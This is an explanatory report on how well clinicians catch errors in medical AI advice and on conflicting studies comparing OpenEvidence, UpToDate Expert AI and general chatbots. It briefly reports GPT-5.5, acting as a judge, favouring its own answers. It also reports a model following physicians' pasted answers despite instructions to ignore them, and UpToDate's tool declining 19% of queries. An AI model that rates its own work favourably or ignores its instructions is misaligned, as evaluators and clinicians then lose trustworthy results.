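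The study made checking easier than it would be in a clinic. Physicians had to rate every passage, whereas a busy clinician might not open the source at all. The software highlighted the sentences relevant to the question, and no answer cited more than five passages. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and textbook; the names might have made weak support look more authoritative. On the other hand, they told physicians not to consult anything else.

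### How often clinicians miss errors

A September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* tested whether junior clinicians could find hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o. According to Ashoo, they found only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection was no better when the stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, and more experienced doctors might do better. Ashoo doesn't mention whether the clinicians had citations to check or how often they flagged true statements.

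A detection rate that low would greatly weaken the human check. If 5% of answers contained a serious error, as in the earlier hypothetical example, clinicians would miss a serious error in 4.2% of all answers instead of 0.5%.

AI training doesn't remove the problem. A randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026 recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions and ordinary reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases.

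NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who received the flawed suggestions chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Diagnostic reasoning scores, which also covered use of evidence and next steps, averaged 73.3% in the flawed group and 84.9% in the other. The suggestions contained errors in only half of the flawed group's cases, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice as wide.

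The trial compared bad AI advice with good AI advice and had no group without AI. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from good advice helping physicians who would have missed the diagnosis alone, rather than from automation bias. Ashoo concludes that AI training and standard medical resources made no difference, but the trial can't show this because every participant had both.

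Experience seems to protect clinicians only partly from wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

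*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of Google's medical model AMIE, offers more encouraging evidence. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, and the paper concludes that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identify its hallucinations. However, they were working in their own field, and they described many of the hallucinations as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. If the 6.5% includes only hallucinations the cardiologists noticed, it doesn't measure how many they missed. AMIE corrected itself when they asked about a hallucination, but a clinician has to suspect an error before asking.

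### Quotations and linked sources

Zhang and colleagues evaluated models' quotations with an automated process that simulated a reader, so their results don't show whether quotations help real clinicians catch more errors.

Studies with clinicians have mostly measured trust. In a 2026 randomised trial with 356 clinicians, Adams, Marx and colleagues tested a system that splits treatment recommendations into single claims and links each one to a guideline. The share who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that shows previews of its source text. They rated UroBot's sources as verifiable 84% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. UroBot also gave better recommendations (73% correct against 50%), so the urologists' preference for it may not be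 due to the previews alone.

Trust is useful only if it rises more for correct recommendations than for wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which people without medical expertise trusted AI answers more when the answers came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. No published trial seems to have tested whether quotations or linked claims help clinicians catch errors.

Whether a quotation helps clinicians catch an error would probably depend on how much of the source it includes. If the apixaban answer quoted only the creatinine criterion, the wrong dose would look better supported than it does with a bare link. Quoting the whole rule, including the requirement for two criteria, would show the evidence of the error beside the dose.

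### Explanations of the reasoning

An explanation could help a clinician see where the model's reasoning fails, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. A review of 45 studies, summarised in Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), found that explanations can increase trust, even in incorrect recommendations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

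The format of AI advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, now an old model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. The last column of the table below shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

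| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% (top choice) | +2.5 (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30.4% |

In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning repeated its wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw the ranked list, but about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. The paper's conclusion that such reasoning helps physicians identify errors therefore holds only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did better overall than those who saw little or no explanation, at least partly because GPT-4 was right more often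 when it reasoned step by step. In cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the reasoning had no significant effect.

The result for the ranked list is more surprising, since doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so physicians stop looking for others. However, GPT-4 made different errors in each format, so some of the gap may reflect which cases it got wrong.

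### Visible uncertainty

A warning beside doubtful advice could direct a clinician's attention to the answers that most need checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. All assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

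Physicians in the trial's treatment group saw ChatGPT's recommendations along with its accuracy on a benchmark, which resembled a label. They also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, which resembled a detector's output. The software averaged ratings from three language models from different families to produce each case's rating. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

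This is the best evidence so far that an interface can reduce the damage from wrong advice. But the published abstract doesn't report results separately for sound and flawed recommendations, so some of the gain could come from participants being more willing to follow good advice. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

Errors should be much rarer in ordinary use than in the trial, so a larger share of the red lights would be false alarms, which could lead to alert fatigue. A green light could also make a confident error harder to catch if all three rating models made the same mistake.

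### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

Clinicians who decide on an answer before seeing the AI's advice can compare the two. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether 70 US physicians did better when they saw an analysis from a customised version of GPT-4 before or after giving their own answers. Physicians who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Both groups did better than physicians using only conventional resources (75%). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first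 scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

The likely reason is that the physicians' answers influenced the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system with the case, and the model sometimes followed those answers despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% when the AI did. An AI answer that repeats the physician's is little use for catching errors. Software could avoid this by recording the clinician's answer but withholding it from the model until the model has answered.

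The trial measured overall performance and did not insert errors into the AI's advice, so it doesn't show which order is better for catching errors. Answering first is not enough on its own, since CORA's users always answered first and still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers when its advice was wrong.

### The missing experiment

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary the correctness of the advice and the quality of its citations separately. Physicians would receive right and wrong answers, some without a source and others with sources that support them, contradict them or merely cover the same topic. This would show whether apparent support makes physicians accept wrong advice, or whether they rate citations as supportive because they already find the advice convincing. The researchers also suggest testing a required check before a physician changes an answer, and a label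 that distinguishes sources that prove the answer from those that only match its subject. No published trial seems to have tested either with clinicians using cited AI answers.

Such experiments need many decisions if errors occur at their natural rate. In the CORA study, only 48 of the 736 decisions (6.5%) involved a correct first answer and wrong advice. Collecting 400 such cases at that rate would take more than 6,000 decisions. Inserting errors, as both trials with AI-trained physicians did, reduces the number needed. But participants who notice that half the advice is wrong may check the rest more carefully than they would in a clinic.

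## Are specialised clinical tools more reliable than general models?

Clinicians can't check every answer closely, so it matters which tools make the fewest mistakes. Companies promote AI tools built for doctors as safer than general chatbots. Two studies from June 2026 compared the two on real clinical questions and reached opposite conclusions. Neither study checked whether the cited sources supported the answers.

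### OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI

OpenEvidence answers a clinical question with a short summary and a list of linked references. Advertising pays for it, so verified health professionals in the United States and Canada can use it for free. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, list licensing deals with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, Wiley and Cochrane. The chief executive has confirmed that the company trained its model on the full text of the *New England Journal*, but it is unclear whether the other deals allow training on full text.

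US clinicians asked OpenEvidence 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, according to a *JAMA* study described in the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026). About 33% of the questions concerned treatment and 14% diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% were outside the physician's own field, where mistakes are harder to notice. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to it.

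UpToDate Expert AI is part of UpToDate, a long-established medical reference owned by Wolters Kluwer Health. UpToDate names each article's authors and discloses their interests, whereas OpenEvidence's answers have no named author. An individual subscription that includes Expert AI costs about $699 a year, according to *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026).

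Neither company has published its system's architecture, and outsiders can't see the system's instructions or how its search works, so changes in its output are hard to interpret. When Martyniuk and McNeil asked OpenEvidence the same question about cervical screening in April and May 2026, the first report had 13 references and the second had 23. A new model, a larger collection or chance could each explain the difference.

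### The study that favoured general models

Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health compared both tools with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models could search the web, so the study did not compare retrieval with answering from memory. They used 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US licensing exam questions, and 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric-based test. They also used 100 real queries that clinicians had sent to the hospital's own GPT system.

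Twelve clinicians, three per answer, rated the answers to the real queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The researchers added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results, as a comparison. The exam and HealthBench scores below come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

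| System | Exam questions | HealthBench | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The real queries are the best evidence here, as Vishwanath and colleagues concluded after peer review. General models may have been trained on the exam and HealthBench questions, and the three general models were also the HealthBench judges. The clinical tools were also at a disadvantage on both tests because their answers dated from September to November 2025, while the general models' answers dated from February 2026. All the answers to the real queries dated from February 2026.

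The systems did not differ significantly in how often raters flagged hallucinations, but the study was too small to show that they hallucinate equally often. In their notes on low-scoring answers, raters mentioned a hallucination or unsupported claim only four times, twice for OpenEvidence and once each for GPT-5.2 and UpToDate. They may have missed others.

OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84. Raters' notes mention missing safety-critical information 12 times for OpenEvidence and two to four times for each general model. These counts are rough, because the notes were optional and the researchers sorted them afterwards, but they cast doubt on Vishwanath and colleagues' view that the clarity score was a sign of weak communication rather than weak knowledge. UpToDate Expert AI declined 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for OpenEvidence and the general models. Some of its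 refusals may have been appropriate.

### The study that favoured OpenEvidence

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. The general models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, again with web search. A group of 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written each answer.

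The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / all comparisons

Physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, a win difference of about 30 percentage points. They rated the two about equal in the other 40%. The table shows each system's average win difference against the other three, in percentage points.

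| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence's largest lead was in source quality, but the physicians behind these figures could not see the citations and could judge the sources only from the text, for instance when an answer named a guideline. Among a smaller group of 49 physicians who saw the citations, the lead was larger, at 59.3 points for source quality and 59.7 for verifiability. The style of the citations may have revealed which answer came from OpenEvidence, so Feng and colleagues treated this analysis as secondary.

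Many of the preferences were mild. Counting only answers that physicians rated "much better" or "much worse" reduces OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy from 24.7 points to 9.6.

### Why the two studies disagree

Each set of questions came from people who had chosen a particular tool, and clinicians may ask a hospital chatbot different questions than they ask OpenEvidence. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, said his hospital's queries tended to be short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer. The published examples don't obviously fit his description. In a random sample of 20 questions from Feng and colleagues' set, every question is a single sentence or phrase, such as what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass.

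The source of the questions can't fully explain the conflicting results, because the studies' results also differ on HealthBench. Physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions and again preferred OpenEvidence, by 14.1 points for accuracy. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored 25 points below GPT-5.2 on HealthBench.

Newer general models don't explain the reversal either. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest on NYU's real queries but below OpenEvidence in the other study. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but Feng and colleagues could not record a version number because the company doesn't provide one.

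How the researchers obtained the answers may matter more. The NYU team had to type every question into OpenEvidence's website. Feng and colleagues used an API, which lets software query OpenEvidence directly, partly because copying answers from the website can spoil the formatting or cut off text. Such problems could have lowered OpenEvidence's clarity score in the NYU study. If the overall score is a plain average of the four ratings, OpenEvidence's average without clarity was about 3.37, closer to the general models' overall scores but still below them.

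The grading also differed. Head-to-head choices can reveal small differences that a four-point scale misses, but this seems more likely to change the size of a gap than its direction. Feng and colleagues matched physicians to questions by specialty, and the NYU study apparently did not. Specialists should be better at spotting factual errors in their field, but they are less typical of OpenEvidence's users, who often ask about fields other than their own.

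Answer length explains much of GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons. Its win difference for accuracy was −23.2 points when its answer was shorter and +2.1 points when it was longer. OpenEvidence led by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter and by 35.9 points when it was longer, so length alone can't account for its lead.

OpenEvidence's involvement is a more serious concern. According to Palmer, the company approached the researchers three days after the NYU paper appeared. It supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the authors is affiliated with OpenEvidence. They set the statistical plan in advance, and the statistician didn't know which system was which. But only 149 of the 12,000 physicians contacted completed the survey, and about half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was 33.8 points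 among account holders and 22.6 among the rest, so familiarity may explain some, but not all, of the lead.

OpenEvidence has in turn accused the NYU team of an undisclosed conflict of interest. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the company's claim that the team had asked for API access to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the journal and hospital required.

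Verifiability is the least reliable of Feng and colleagues' measures. Agreement between physicians (weighted kappa) was only 0.09, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 for the other measures. Random disagreement would not by itself favour one system, but agreement this low suggests that physicians interpreted "easier to verify" differently. Most of the physicians had no citations to open. Agreement was also low in the NYU study, at 0.10 to 0.20 on a similar scale, although raters there were usually within one point of each other.

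### LLM judges ranked the systems differently

Feng and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but not about the order of the rest. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

| Judge | Average agreement with physicians' ranking |
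|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 |
| All three models together | −0.067 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 |

As a judge, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially for accuracy and clinical utility, but physicians ranked those answers last on all five measures. Combining the three judges did not fix the problem. This is a reason to distrust the NYU study's HealthBench scores, which also came from a panel of models judging their own answers.

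But judge bias doesn't fully explain OpenEvidence's low HealthBench score. In Feng and colleagues' study, LLM judges mostly ranked OpenEvidence first. The NYU judges also followed rubrics, which could have either reduced their bias or rewarded features that OpenEvidence's answers lacked.

### A third comparison, based on harm

The July 2026 version of Wu and colleagues' NOHARM study provides some evidence that specialised clinical tools are more reliable. Palmer reports that OpenEvidence and tools from Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. The differences among the four tools were not statistically significant. The comparison did not include UpToDate Expert AI.

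This result is more independent than Feng and colleagues', because OpenEvidence neither supplied the questions nor ran the test. However, the researchers had already sent companies their results from an earlier round and published some sample cases, so the companies could have adjusted their systems, though there is no sign that they did. Most severe errors in NOHARM are omissions, so thorough answers score better. This makes it harder to explain the contrast with NYU, where raters often found OpenEvidence incomplete.

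The best tool may also depend on the task. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher interviewed by Spichak, uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but asks a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

### Real references, mostly American

OpenEvidence rarely seems to invent references. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 citations in the tool's responses to 150 prompts. They confirmed no fabrications but found attribution errors in three abstracts. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early studies, also found that the tool avoided fabricated citations, although its accuracy varied in complex cases.

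Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported the claims. Their figures work out to about 33 citations per response, far more than a busy clinician could open. In July 2026 OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade. According to HIT Consultant, it rates the certainty of the cited literature using an adapted version of GRADE, a standard framework for assessing evidence. This could help a clinician distinguish a large trial from a small observational study. But a high grade doesn't show that the answer is right, because an answer can misreport a strong trial.

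Real references may also be unsuitable for the patient's country. In *Promise or Precaution*, Benjamin, Masters and colleagues (2026) had 11 clinicians in six countries ask OpenEvidence about ten common clinical scenarios, stating where they worked. They rated 88% of the responses completely or almost entirely accurate. Yet most references were American, and none came from the Global South. The answers for a feverish child in Kenya did not mention malaria, and those for a Canadian patient with a suspected heart attack did not cite Canadian heart guidelines.

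The searches date from mid-2025, and the clinicians who rated the answers also wrote the study. Only three of them worked in the United States, so the comparison between countries is weak evidence. The missing malaria diagnosis is a clear failure regardless of the ratings. The study did not test general models, which may have the same bias. In Martyniuk and McNeil's single comparison, 68% of UpToDate's references were American, compared with 92% and 83% in OpenEvidence's two reports.

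### What a fair comparison would need

OpenEvidence has since replaced the versions in these studies. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the company announced three new models for US clinicians in September 2026 and said that a model, Darwin, had scored 100% on MedQA. A perfect exam score is weak evidence of better clinical answers. The chief executive had objected to the NYU study partly because models can memorise public tests, and Palmer reports that he would not give researchers API access for multiple-choice benchmarks. No independent comparison of the new models with current general models seems to have been published.

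A fair comparison would mix questions from several hospitals, countries and AI tools. An independent group would recruit and pay the raters. The researchers would collect every system's answers in the same week and record the versions where possible. They would ask each question several times, since answers vary, and test both the API and the ordinary website to see whether formatting affects the result.

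The raters would need to check the answers for errors as well as choose the one they prefer. Specialists could grade false claims and dangerous omissions by severity, while other reviewers checked whether each citation supported its claim. Feng and colleagues have released their questions, answers and ratings, so another team could already score those answers with the NYU rubric. This would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the grading.
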